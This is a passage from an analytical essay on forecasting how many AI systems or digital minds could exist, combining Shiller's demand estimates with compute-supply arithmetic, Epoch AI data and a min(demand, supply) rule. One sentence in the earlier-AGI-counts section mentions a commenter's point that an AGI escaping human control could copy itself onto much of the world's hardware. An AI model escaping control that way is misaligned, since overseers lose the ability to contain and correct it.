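Salesforce's results support the same conclusion. CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings* put token usage in October 2025 at nearly 540 billion. A billion agents would have used about 540 tokens each that month, or 17 a day, which is roughly one sentence. Agentforce was also earning just over $500 million a year at the time, or about 50 cents per agent if there had been a billion. Yet its annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in 2026, according to the Miami Herald. Spending can therefore grow quickly even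 when a forecast of the number of agents is wrong by orders of magnitude.

None of these figures can be used to test Shiller's estimate directly. His median for 2030 is 4.82 million digital minds, while IDC expects 1 billion agents in 2029. IDC counts agents inside business applications, standalone agents from software companies and agents that firms build for themselves. Few of them need a stable personality or goals of their own. If 0.5% of them qualified as digital minds, that would be about 5 million, close to Shiller's median. IDC's sponsored forecast of 1.3 billion agents for 2028 is close to Shiller's median of 1.34 billion digital minds for 2050 only by coincidence, since the two forecasts count different things 22 years apart.

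### What companies have counted so far

The counts available by late 2026 use different units, and none covers the whole population. Shiller reports that the companion services Character.AI and Replika claim millions of users, which is already close to his median for 2030. His forecast therefore depends heavily on what fraction of these companions will qualify, and he thinks most of today's products have too little memory and consistency to qualify. Large demand can also be brief. Tamagotchi and similar virtual pets have sold hundreds of millions of units, but owners tend to lose interest.

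IDC says that 40% of US enterprises and 27% of Chinese ones have put agents into production. These are percentages of companies, so one with a single agent counts as much as one with ten thousand. Counting the agents is harder. PepsiCo told SiliconANGLE that it had rolled out Agentforce to 1.5 million stores, which could mean one agent serving all of them or 1.5 million separate agents.

Counts of concurrent systems are rarer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has had roughly 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. If people used each virtual friend for 6 hours a week, about 840,000 virtual friends would average 30,000 running at once. The Anthropic figure covers one platform at an AI company, so it can't be scaled up to the world.

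IDC's forecast includes activity figures, but they are hard to convert into a number of concurrent systems. IDC expects a billion agents to perform 217 billion actions and use 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day in 2029. Perilli's presentation labels the second figure as tokens, which would mean 17 tokens per action, too few for most agents to read a request and act on it. If these are tokens, and an agent processes 100 a second while running, only about 430,000 of the billion agents would be running at an average moment. If they are calls to a model and each call uses 1,000 tokens, the number would be about 430 million. A forecaster would have to find out which is right before comparing IDC's billion agents with the supply of computing.

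These records are most useful for setting the inputs of a demand model. Evidence that companies adopt agents slowly should lower the estimated first-year adoption or move the assumed launch date back. Agentforce's rapid revenue growth is a reason to keep a wide range for yearly adoption growth. A vendor's target shouldn't set the median of any input, though it may suggest how high the upper end of a range could go.

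### The running example's demand distribution

The running example needs a single distribution for demand in 2050. A log-normal fits Shiller's totals well:

- The median is 1.34 billion.
- The 97.5th percentile is 91.3 billion, which is 68 times the median. The base-10 logarithm of 68 is 1.83.
- The 97.5th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.96 standard deviations above the median. Dividing 1.83 by 1.96 gives a log spread of about 0.94.
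- A log-normal with this median and log spread has a mean of about 14 billion. Shiller's reported mean is 12.1 billion.

Comparing the means is a useful check because the fit used only the median and the 97.5th percentile. An error of about 15% is small for a distribution whose 90% interval runs from 38 million to 47 billion. The same method works badly for 2030, where it gives a log spread of 1.36 and a mean of about 660 million, compared with Shiller's 265 million. Many products won't have launched by then, so the distributions for individual uses have much of their probability at zero, which a log-normal can't represent.

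The log-normal for 2050 has a similar weakness. It gives less than a 0.1% chance to a population below 1 million, while Shiller's conclusion allows for "nearly none". A forecaster who thinks there is a 5% chance that digital minds never catch on should model that outcome separately and use the log-normal for the other 95%.

The fit also carries over the assumption that all uses boom together. If the uses were less closely related, the distribution would be narrower, but its mean would still be 12.1 billion. With a log spread of 0.6, for example, the median would be about 4.7 billion, more than three times Shiller's figure. The running example keeps his published median because it is the figure people quote, but that median may well be too low even if all his inputs are right.

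The log spread itself may be too small for a different reason. In Shiller's results it falls from 1.36 for 2030 to 0.94 for 2050, even though Shiller says the 2040s and 2050s are the hardest years to predict. The spread narrows because more products have launched and reached their ceilings by 2050, and the model draws those ceilings from fixed ranges. Someone making a real forecast would probably want wider ranges for the later years.

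To compare this distribution with supply, the running example treats every system as a virtual friend, with an active share of 0.036. Multiplying by this share gives the median of 48 million concurrent systems calculated earlier, a mean of about 500 million, and a 90% interval from 1.4 million to 1.7 billion. The log spread stays at 0.94 because multiplying a log-normal by a fixed number doesn't change its log spread. If the active share were uncertain, with an independent log spread of 0.4, the combined log spread would be the square root of 0.94² + 0.4², or 1.02.

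## Building the supply-side estimate as a probability distribution

The supply-side estimate rests on one line of arithmetic:

N = K × f ÷ c

N is the number of concurrent systems, K is the world's AI computing capacity in FLOP/s, f is the compute share and c is the compute per system. For 2050, the plausible ranges of K, f and c each span almost three orders of magnitude or more.

Shiller introduces the method with an example in which the world has 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s in 2050, digital minds get 0.1% of it, and one mind needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That share could run 2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁸ = 20,000 minds, the figure he gives in brackets, though he mistakenly writes "two thousand" in the text. The 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is a thousand times the highest requirement he later considers for one mind. With that highest requirement, the same hardware could run 20 million minds, and with the lowest it could run 14 billion.

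### Computing capacity

Today's capacity is fairly well known. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to 20 million of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running, on the assumption that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100 a rating of about 15,800, in a unit that multiplies trillions of operations a second by the number of bits. Dividing by 8 gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, so the running stock comes to

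16 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two, which is a standard deviation of only about 0.09 in log10 units. Nearly all the uncertainty in the 2050 estimate therefore comes from growth between now and then.

Shiller projects that growth from yearly production. Nvidia had announced sales of 3.5 million Blackwell chips, its latest design. He assumes that these were 75% of Nvidia's output and that Nvidia provided 80% of the world's supply, so Blackwell chips made up 60% of the world total. That implies a total of 5.8 million chips, which he rounds to 5 million. His figure for 2025 is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s.

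Shiller assumes that chips last five years and that owners then retire a third of the survivors each year. If production never changed, the stock of chips in use would settle at five full years of production, plus two thirds of a year's, plus four ninths, and so on. The fractions add up to 2, so the stock would be 7 times yearly production. (His table levels off nearer 8 times, apparently because it counts six full years.) Retirement makes the stock level off once growth stops, but it makes little difference while sales grow quickly. If sales multiply by 2.5 each year, the last two years account for 84% of all the capacity ever sold.

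Shiller's five scenarios differ in how long chips keep improving and how far production expands:

| Scenario | Computing per dollar, compared with 2025 | Production, compared with 2025 | Capacity in 2030 (FLOP/s) | Capacity in 2050 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | 1× | 1× | 7.80 × 10²² | 1.03 × 10²³ |
| Rather conservative | 4× | 3× | 2.67 × 10²³ | 1.99 × 10²⁴ |
| Moderate | 16× | 10× | 6.16 × 10²³ | 3.25 × 10²⁵ |
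| Rather optimistic | 64× | 25× | 7.11 × 10²³ | 3.97 × 10²⁶ |
| Highly optimistic | 512× | 50× | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 3.11 × 10²⁷ |

"Production" here means the AI chips that a given amount of spending can buy at today's prices. The world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI chips in the moderate scenario and about $5 trillion in the highly optimistic one, roughly as much as it now spends on all information technology.

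The stated assumptions don't quite reproduce the 2050 column. For the moderate scenario, 1.3 × 10²² × 16 × 10 × 8 is 1.7 × 10²⁵, about half of Shiller's figure. His figures for the other three growth scenarios are 1.2 to 2.4 times what the same calculation gives. His model may include growth that the text doesn't describe. The scenarios span a factor of 30,000, so a discrepancy of about a factor of two is tolerable.

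Shiller's starting point is also lower than the measured stock, by a factor of 2.5. One reason is that it covers only a single year's production, and he acknowledges in a footnote that it leaves out earlier chips. The number format probably explains much of the rest, because chips perform fewer operations a second when each number has more bits. His total of 1.3 × 10²² operations a second, divided among 5.8 million chips, is 2.2 × 10¹⁵ each, which is his rating for Nvidia's B200 in a 32-bit format. He rates the H100 at 10¹⁵ in that format, so the 16 million H100-equivalents provide 1.6 × 10²², only 1.2 times his total.

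The missing chips hardly affect the 2050 estimate, because owners will have retired almost all of them by then. Production in 2025 matters more, since every scenario multiplies it. If sales were growing 2.5-fold a year, companies sold about 12 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Those chips can perform 1.2 × 10²² FLOP/s in the 32-bit format or 2.4 × 10²² in the 8-bit one, so Shiller's base is either about right or too low by a factor of nearly two, depending on the format.

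Shiller's growth rates look slow for the next few years. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Five more years of growth at 2.5 times a year would take the stock from 3.2 × 10²² to 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s in 2030, three times the highly optimistic scenario. Capacity would pass the moderate scenario's 2050 level around 2033 and the highly optimistic one around 2038. Most of the uncertainty about K in 2050 is therefore about when this growth will slow. Shiller calls the scenarios lower bounds because they leave out radically better hardware and the possibility that AI will speed up chip design.

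Electricity could slow the growth in computing. Shiller calculates that 1% of the world's electricity would support about 10²³ FLOP/s at present efficiency, and he estimates that efficiency improves by around 40% a year. The moderate scenario needs 325 times as much computing from that 1%, which would take 17 years of improvement at this rate. The highly optimistic scenario would need 24 years of it and 10% of the world's electricity. Both are possible by 2050, but the second leaves almost no time to spare.

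FLOP/s is also an imperfect measure of how many systems the chips can run. A chip producing text often waits for data from memory, so faster arithmetic alone may not help. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year on an index that includes memory and communication between chips, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew by a factor of 2.6. If both rates continued for four years, the gap between the two measures would grow about tenfold. The difference can't last indefinitely, because relieving one bottleneck helps only until another takes its place. But a forecast for 2030 in FLOP/s could easily be several times too low.

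### Compute share

K is a peak rate, and real chips run well below it, so the compute share has to account for both how much of their peak the chips achieve and how much of that computing goes to the systems being counted. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips achieve 5% to 30% of their peak while serving users. If the world's chips average 10%, then a compute share of 0.1% means that digital minds get 1% of the computing actually done.

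Shiller gives f a range of 0.001% to 10%. It might be near 10% if imitating human brains or training on human data is one of the best ways to build AGI and operators use their hardware very efficiently. It might be near 0.001% if digital minds are a niche product, perhaps overseeing specialised tools that do most of the computing. He thinks 0.001% to 0.1% is the most plausible part of the range and admits that the outer limits "aren't particularly principled".

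These arguments are about what people will want. Someone who expects the world to have ten billion AI friends will choose a higher compute share f than someone who expects ten million. Any supply-side estimate that includes a guessed f therefore contains a small demand forecast, which is much cruder than the sixteen-use model because it has no buyers, prices or adoption rates.

A forecaster can keep demand out of the supply-side estimate by setting f to the highest share of computing that digital minds could plausibly get. OpenAI's use of its chips gives a rough idea of that limit. Epoch AI estimates that 44% of the company's computing goes to running models and the rest to training and experiments. If the chips run at 5% to 30% of peak, running models uses 2% to 13% of their rated capacity. If the world's chips were used the same way, a share of 10%, Shiller's upper limit, would take up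 most or all of the computing that now serves users. His limit is therefore a sensible ceiling, even though he didn't derive it this way.

### Compute per system

Nobody knows how much computing a digital mind will need, so forecasters base their estimates on things that already exist. Shiller considers brains and language models. His figure for a human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, comes from Joe Carlsmith, who surveyed methods for estimating how much computing would match the brain's abilities. Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any such figure is only a rough equivalent. Much of the brain runs the body and processes the senses, and Shiller suggests that the parts needed for a mind might account for only 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

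For a language model the calculation is more direct. Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter (each number in the model's weights), one to multiply and one to add. Llama-2 7B has 7 billion parameters, and Shiller equates one second of a mind's activity with 100 tokens:

2 × 7 billion × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

Two of his other benchmarks need correcting. For Llama-3 405B, the same formula gives 8.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a tenth of the figure he reports. For a mouse brain, he divides the human figure by a thousand in the text and gets 10¹², but his table has 7 × 10¹³. The next table shows how many systems each benchmark allows if K is 3.25 × 10²⁵ and f is 0.1%.

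| Benchmark | Shiller's table (FLOP/s) | Corrected (FLOP/s) | Concurrent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 33 million |
| Parts of the brain used for thinking | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 325 million |
| Llama-3 405B, 100 tokens a second | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 × 10¹³ | 401 million |
| Llama-2 7B, 100 tokens a second | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹² | 23 billion |
| Mouse brain | 7 × 10¹³ | 10¹² | 33 billion |

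Shiller argues that AI models are a better guide than brains, because future systems probably won't imitate biology. He also thinks small models will keep improving, and that today's models fall short of being minds because of how companies design and train them, not because they are too small. This is a reasonable case for a low c, but operators may not choose the smallest model that works. If computing is cheap, they could give each AI friend a bigger model. Shiller imagines services using 10,000 times the computing they need because it makes their relationship advice slightly better.

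### Epoch AI's estimate from tokens

Another way to estimate c is to calculate how much computing it takes to do one person's work. The inputs come from Epoch AI's token comparison, which also produced its estimate of 7 million digital workers.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ operations a day at realistic efficiency. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on usage falls in the same range. ChatGPT was probably sending 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for software that calls the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two calculations into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly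 processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

It is harder to estimate how many tokens match a person's working day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one. Epoch AI also used software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long skilled people take to do the tasks it gives AI systems. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could deploy 2.4 to 24 million workers.

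Epoch AI's median of 7 million is near the middle of the range from METR's tasks. The comparison with human thought seems mainly to have raised the top of the 90% interval, which is about 300 million. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total, or 7% of those running worldwide at the end of 2025. If everyone else used their chips as OpenAI does, the corresponding worldwide number would be about 100 million.

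Epoch AI's figure of about 100,000 workers from the brain benchmark uses the same hardware. That hardware performs 10²⁵ operations a day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is enough for about 116,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Epoch AI says its rounded figure of 100,000 is around 500 times smaller than its token-based estimate, but that estimate is 7 million, which is only 70 times larger. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million, which is close to the mean of Epoch AI's distribution, so the article may have compared the wrong figures.

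Even the factor of 70 overstates the disagreement. The brain calculation counts minds that run around the clock, while each digital worker replaces someone who works eight hours a day. Running all day, 116,000 brains could do the work of about 350,000 people, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 20. The remaining gap reflects how little computing a language model uses for each word. At the pace of human thought, about 8 tokens a second, GPT-5 needs 1 to 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, hundreds of times less than the brain benchmark. It also uses more tokens than a person would, which offsets some of that advantage. The brain benchmark also covers seeing, moving and everything else a brain does, much of which GPT-5 can't do.

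Epoch AI's estimate implies a value for c. Dividing 10²⁵ operations a day among 7 million workers gives each one 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s if the operations are spread over 24 hours, or 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s if they are done in eight. Both values are close to the middle, on a logarithmic scale, of the range from Llama-2 7B to the human brain.

### Earlier counts of AGIs

Estimates of how many AGIs could run soon after the first is built use the same formula, but usually with the developer's computing power instead of the world's. *Counting AGIs* collects several of these estimates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated between 100,000 and 100 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

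The essay's estimates for 2030 depend heavily on c. It estimates that there would be only about 7,800 AGIs if the computing needed for each token rises in proportion to the computing used in training, but 6.1 billion if each token needs no more computing than it did for GPT-4. Both figures assume that an AGI produces 13 tokens a second. The brain benchmark gives 22 million. The simple average of all the essay's estimates, across all years, is 2.8 billion, but dropping the ten highest and ten lowest cuts it to 61 million.

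A comment on the essay also objects to K because the calculation assumes that AGIs run only on the computing that trained them. If the model leaked onto the internet, or an AGI escaped human control, copies might run on much of the world's hardware. Shiller's K avoids this problem because it covers computing worldwide.

### Combining the three ranges

The running example treats each of these ranges as the 95% interval of a log-normal distribution. For K, the range from 1.03 × 10²³ to 3.11 × 10²⁷ spans 4.48 orders of magnitude. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation of log₁₀ K is 4.48 / 3.92 = 1.14.

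| Input | Range | Median used | Log spread | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, capacity | 1.03 × 10²³ to 3.11 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s | 3.25 × 10²⁵ | 1.14 | 45% |
| f, compute share | 0.001% to 10% | 0.1% | 1.02 | 36% |
| c, compute per system | 1.4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 3.7 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | 18% |

The medians for f and c are the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. For K, the example uses Shiller's moderate scenario, which is 1.8 times the midpoint. Together they give

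3.25 × 10²⁵ × 0.001 ÷ (3.7 × 10¹³) = about 870 million concurrent systems.

This is lower than the 2.32 billion in Shiller's moderate scenario, one of many results in his grid, because the running example uses 27 times the compute per system but only ten times the compute share.

Log spreads don't simply add. The logarithm of N is log K + log f − log c, and when independent quantities are added or subtracted, their variances add. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the total log spread is

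√(1.143² + 1.020² + 0.728²) = 1.70.

Adding the three log spreads directly would give 2.89, which would be right only if high K always came with high f and low c. With every input at its least favourable extreme, the formula gives about 1,000 systems, and with every input at its most favourable it gives 220 trillion, a span of more than 11 orders of magnitude. The 95% interval for the combined distribution spans 6.7 orders of magnitude, because three independent inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

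The 90% interval runs from 1.4 million to about 540 billion concurrent systems. The mean is useless as a summary of a distribution this wide, because it is about 1.8 trillion, some 2,000 times the median, and the true number has only a 2.5% chance of exceeding it. The supply-side estimate is much less certain than the demand-side estimate, whose distribution has a log spread of 0.94.

Squaring also gives the largest log spread a disproportionate influence on the total. Halving the log spread of c would reduce the total only from 1.70 to 1.57, while halving that of K would reduce it to 1.38. Learning more about when growth in chip production will end would therefore narrow the estimate more than learning more about the size of future models.

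The inputs may not be independent, though. Shiller suggests that people might use computing less carefully and find new uses for it if it were plentiful. If cheap hardware led operators to run larger models, K and c would rise together and their effects would partly cancel. A correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms would reduce the total log spread to 1.43. If cheap hardware led people to run far more digital minds, K and f would rise together, and the same correlation would increase the spread to 2.01. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger, so independence is a fair starting assumption.

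Treating the ranges as 95% intervals is a bigger assumption, which Shiller does not make. If they were 90% intervals, the total log spread would be 2.02. The median also depends on judgement. Using 0.01%, the midpoint of the values Shiller considers most plausible for f, would reduce the median from 870 million to 87 million. Raising K to match the recent growth in chip sales would raise the median again.

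### The ceiling distribution

For the question of whether supply could limit demand, a guess about how much computing people will devote to digital minds is no help. The running example therefore also has a version with f fixed at 10%:

3.25 × 10²⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (3.7 × 10¹³) = about 87 billion concurrent systems.

Fixing f removes its contribution to the spread, leaving

√(1.143² + 0.728²) = 1.36.

The 90% interval runs from about 500 million to 15 trillion systems. This distribution describes how many systems the world's chips could run if digital minds got about as much computing as they plausibly could, whether or not anyone wanted that many. The compute share, f, could exceed the upper limit assumed here. If operators learned to keep their chips at 60% of peak and gave half of that work to digital minds, f would be 30% and the median would be about 260 billion.

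## Using supply as a ceiling on demand

Supply limits how many AI systems can exist, but spare capacity doesn't create demand, so the actual number need not lie between the demand-side and supply-side estimates. In the invented town, about 540 tutors are running at an average moment because that meets the pupils' demand, although the data centre could run 25,000. Averaging the two figures gives about 12,800, far more tutors than the pupils would use. If the data centre could run only 300 tutors, 300 would be running, however many pupils were waiting.

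Forecasters have to decide whether their supply figure is a limit on demand or a second estimate of the same number. If they assume the largest share of compute that the systems could plausibly get, the supply figure is a ceiling. If they instead guess the share the systems will get, the figure already includes a forecast of demand, so pooling the two estimates makes more sense than using one to cap the other.

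### The short-side rule

Where supply is a ceiling, the number realised is the smaller of what is demanded and what can be supplied:

N = min(D, S)

All three quantities must be in the same unit, which in the running example is concurrent systems.

Economists developed the statistics of this rule for markets in which prices don't move enough to match buyers with sellers. In *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, Jaffee and Fair (1972) noted that the quantity traded in such a market need not equal either demand or supply. The number of houses started in a given month, for example, doesn't show whether demand or supply limited construction. Jaffee and Fair developed four ways of estimating both sides from such data and tried them on housing and mortgages. In *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium*, Nelson and Maddala (1974) used one equation for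 demand, one for supply, and a third that set the observed quantity to the smaller of the two. In one version of their model, the direction of the price change shows which of the two is smaller. Forecasters of AI populations use the rule in reverse, starting with estimates of demand and supply to estimate the quantity.

In *Methods of Estimation for Models of Markets with Bounded Price Variation*, Maddala (1979) argues that the rule holds only where some mechanism rations the scarce side. On a futures exchange with price limits, nothing is traded when the market price would fall outside the limits. Under farm price supports, the government buys the surplus, so farmers sell more than consumers want. Something like the farm case could happen with AI. A company with idle chips might use them to run simulated characters that no customer had asked for, and Shiller expects people to find new uses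 of some kind for abundant computing. The AI population would then exceed the demand estimated from customers.

The rule can also overestimate the number of systems when a forecaster applies it to world totals. Andreassen (1993), in *Theoretical and Econometric Modeling of Disequilibrium*, describes models that add up many small markets, some short of supply and others short of demand. Suppose one region has demand for 60 million systems and enough chips to run 40 million, while another has demand for 40 million and enough chips to run 60 million. Worldwide demand and supply are both 100 million, but if neither region can use the other's chips, only 80 million systems run.

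### Applying the rule to distributions

The smaller of two numbers exceeds x only if both of them do. If demand and supply are independent, the chance of that is

P(N > x) = P(D > x) × P(S > x).

In the running example, demand has a 7.9% chance of exceeding 1 billion concurrent systems. Supply has a 92.4% chance of doing so if digital minds can get up to 10% of the world's computing capacity. The chance that more than 1 billion are running is therefore 0.079 × 0.924, or 7.3%.

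Skipping this step and taking the smaller of the two means gives only an upper limit on the mean of N. In every possible future N is no larger than D or S, so its mean can't exceed the mean of either, and it can be well below both. Suppose demand and supply are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 million or 100 million. Each has a mean of 50.5 million. But N is 100 million only when both are high, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1 million otherwise, so its mean is 25.75 million.

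The next table applies the rule to the running example, first with the 10% ceiling and then with the compute share fixed at 0.1%. Median supply is 87 billion in the first case and 870 million in the second, with a log spread of 1.36 in both.

| | Demand alone | 10% ceiling | Share fixed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that supply is below demand | – | 2% | 22% |
| Median | 48 million | 47 million | 31 million |
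| Mean | 490 million | 410 million | 210 million |
| 97.5th percentile | 3.3 billion | 2.8 billion | 1.4 billion |

The 10% ceiling barely changes the median but lowers the mean by about 16%. Shortages happen mostly in futures where demand is extremely high, and those futures contribute most of the mean. A forecaster who needs only the median for 2050 could therefore ignore the ceiling, but should include it when estimating the mean.

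### Which input decides the matter

The compute share has the largest effect on the chance of a shortage:

| Compute share available | Median supply | Chance that supply is below demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 8.7 million | 67% |
| 0.01% | 87 million | 44% |
| 0.1% | 870 million | 22% |
| 1% | 8.7 billion | 9% |
| 10% | 87 billion | 2% |

Other inputs matter less. With the share at 10%, the chance of a shortage is 2%. It rises to 26% if the world's capacity is fixed at Shiller's "highly conservative" figure, which assumes that chips and production never improve. It rises to 11% if every system needs as much computing as a human brain, and to 14% if all the systems run continuously instead of for 6 hours a week.

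The low shares in the table are hard to defend as ceilings, though. Median demand needs only 0.0055% of the capacity in Shiller's moderate scenario. If digital minds were getting 0.001% and customers wanted five times as many, operators could move chips from other work, and probably would if the customers were willing to pay. The 22% in the middle row is therefore the chance that demand exceeds a guess about how much computing people would choose to devote to digital minds, not the chance of a shortage.

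The 10% ceiling is generous, however, because digital minds could reach it only by displacing nearly all other AI products, unless chips run closer to their peak performance than they do now. A 1% share, which gives a 9% chance of a shortage, may be closer to what digital minds could get in competition with other uses.

These figures also assume that demand and supply are independent, but strong demand would probably lead companies to buy more chips, so the two should rise together. A correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms would cut the chance of a shortage from 2% to 0.3% with the 10% ceiling, and from 22% to 15% with the 0.1% share.

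### What a shortage does to prices

So far the rule has treated demand as a fixed number, but people want fewer systems at higher prices. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If it is constant, the quantity demanded at price p is

D × (p ÷ p₀)^(−ε),

where D is the quantity demanded at the original price p₀. In a shortage, the price rises until this equals S. It therefore rises by a factor of (D ÷ S)^(1/ε), which for a tenfold shortage is 10^(1/ε).

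| Elasticity | Price after a tenfold shortage | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times higher | 10 times higher |
| 1 | 10 times higher | Unchanged |
| 2 | 3.2 times higher | About a third of the original |

The number of systems running is S in all three cases. While capacity is fixed, the price determines who gets the systems, not how many there are.

There is some evidence on ε for language models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied business purchases through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and found short-run elasticities just above 1. Their preferred estimates use day-to-day differences in price between companies offering the same model. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

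The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. A business that stops buying a model from one company may buy it from another, which reduces demand for the first seller but not for the market. In a general shortage, buyers can't switch to a cheaper seller. An elasticity between 0.5 and 1 therefore seems more plausible for a sudden shortage. At those values, a tenfold shortage would raise prices by a factor of 10 to 100. Over several years, the elasticity should be higher because users can redesign their software or change their habits. None of this evidence covers consumers buying AI friends.

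If capacity far exceeds demand, competition also pushes the price down towards the cost of running the chips, and people find more uses. A demand estimate should therefore state the price it assumes. Shiller uses demand to mean roughly the number of systems people would want if they were virtually free. On that definition, demand can fall below the estimate when computing is expensive but can't rise much above it, however cheap computing becomes.

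### How quickly capacity responds

A high price also makes chips more profitable. After a tenfold shortage, a chip earns between 3 and 100 times as much as before on the elasticities in the table, so its owner has a strong reason to buy more. The speed of the response depends on what has to change:

- Operators can move existing chips from training or other products within days or weeks, which raises the compute share.
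- Chips that factories are already making take about three months to go from sale to operation.
- New chip factories, power stations and grid connections usually take years.

Chip sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If capacity grew at the same rate, it would rise by only about 26% in three months, which would do little to relieve a tenfold shortage. Growing tenfold would take about two and a half years, and that would close the gap only if demand stayed constant.

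The short-side rule with S at today's capacity therefore describes the next few months well. For a forecast of 2050, it is better to estimate how much capacity the industry could build by then if demand were strong. Shiller's capacity scenarios partly do this by assuming that production expands by up to 50 times, but the expansion does not depend on demand for digital minds.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a compute crunch

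Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of tokens with the demand for them and finds that demand is growing much faster. To measure supply, it estimates how many tokens a second all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Companies had bought 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

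To answer a request, a chip first processes the whole input in parallel, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast it can calculate. It then generates the output one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast it can fetch data from memory. The chip can calculate for one request while it fetches data for another, so Epoch AI takes the total time to be the longer of the calculating time and the fetching time.

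For a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving B users, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, calculating takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds and fetching takes about 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. The two times are equal at 869 users. Adding users up to that number raises the rack's total output, because one pass through the model's weights serves all of them, but adding more after that only makes each answer slower. After further refinements, the theoretical output is just over 600,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI then adjusted its calculation to match 111 real test runs of Kimi K2.5, a similar AI model, which reduced the figure to 400,000.

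Multiplying by the number of racks and adding the GB300s gives the totals below. The last column divides each total by the 100 tokens per second that Shiller assumes for one mind.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens a second, worldwide | Minds at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 200 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 60 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 5 million |

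The last column is somewhat too high, because Epoch AI requires only 35 tokens a second for each user and faster service lowers the total. The length of the input matters far more. An AI friend that rereads months of conversation before each reply could need 40 times as much hardware as one with a short memory, even if both run on the same model. The formula Shiller uses for the computing each system needs, two operations per parameter, doesn't account for input length.

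Epoch AI has no direct measure of demand, so it uses several proxies. Google recently reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, probably counting both input and output. At eight input tokens for each output token, that is about 130 million output tokens a second, which the chips could easily supply. Another proxy is heavy use by programmers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens each per day. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough to buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers worldwide, and 47% of developers in one survey used AI daily. If all the daily users used tokens at the Meta or Apple rate, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

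That range is below the 6 billion that the chips could supply for medium-length requests, but demand could outgrow supply. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers have both been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would rise 2.9-fold each year. Starting from the end of 2025, demand would overtake supply for medium-length requests after about five months using the high proxy, or a little over three years using the low one. For the longest requests, the high proxy is already eight times supply.

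These dates are rough for several reasons. The token counts mix large and small models, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. Prices changed while the counts grew, so cheaper tokens may explain part of the growth. The supply figure leaves out 60% of the world's capacity but assumes that the other 40% does no training. Even so, there are signs of rationing. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times.

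### Is computing the limit?

Shiller expects that computing power won't be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, partly because the industry has supplied enough processors for the past half-century. Most of the apparent conflict between his view and Epoch AI's finding arises because they concern different dates and kinds of use.

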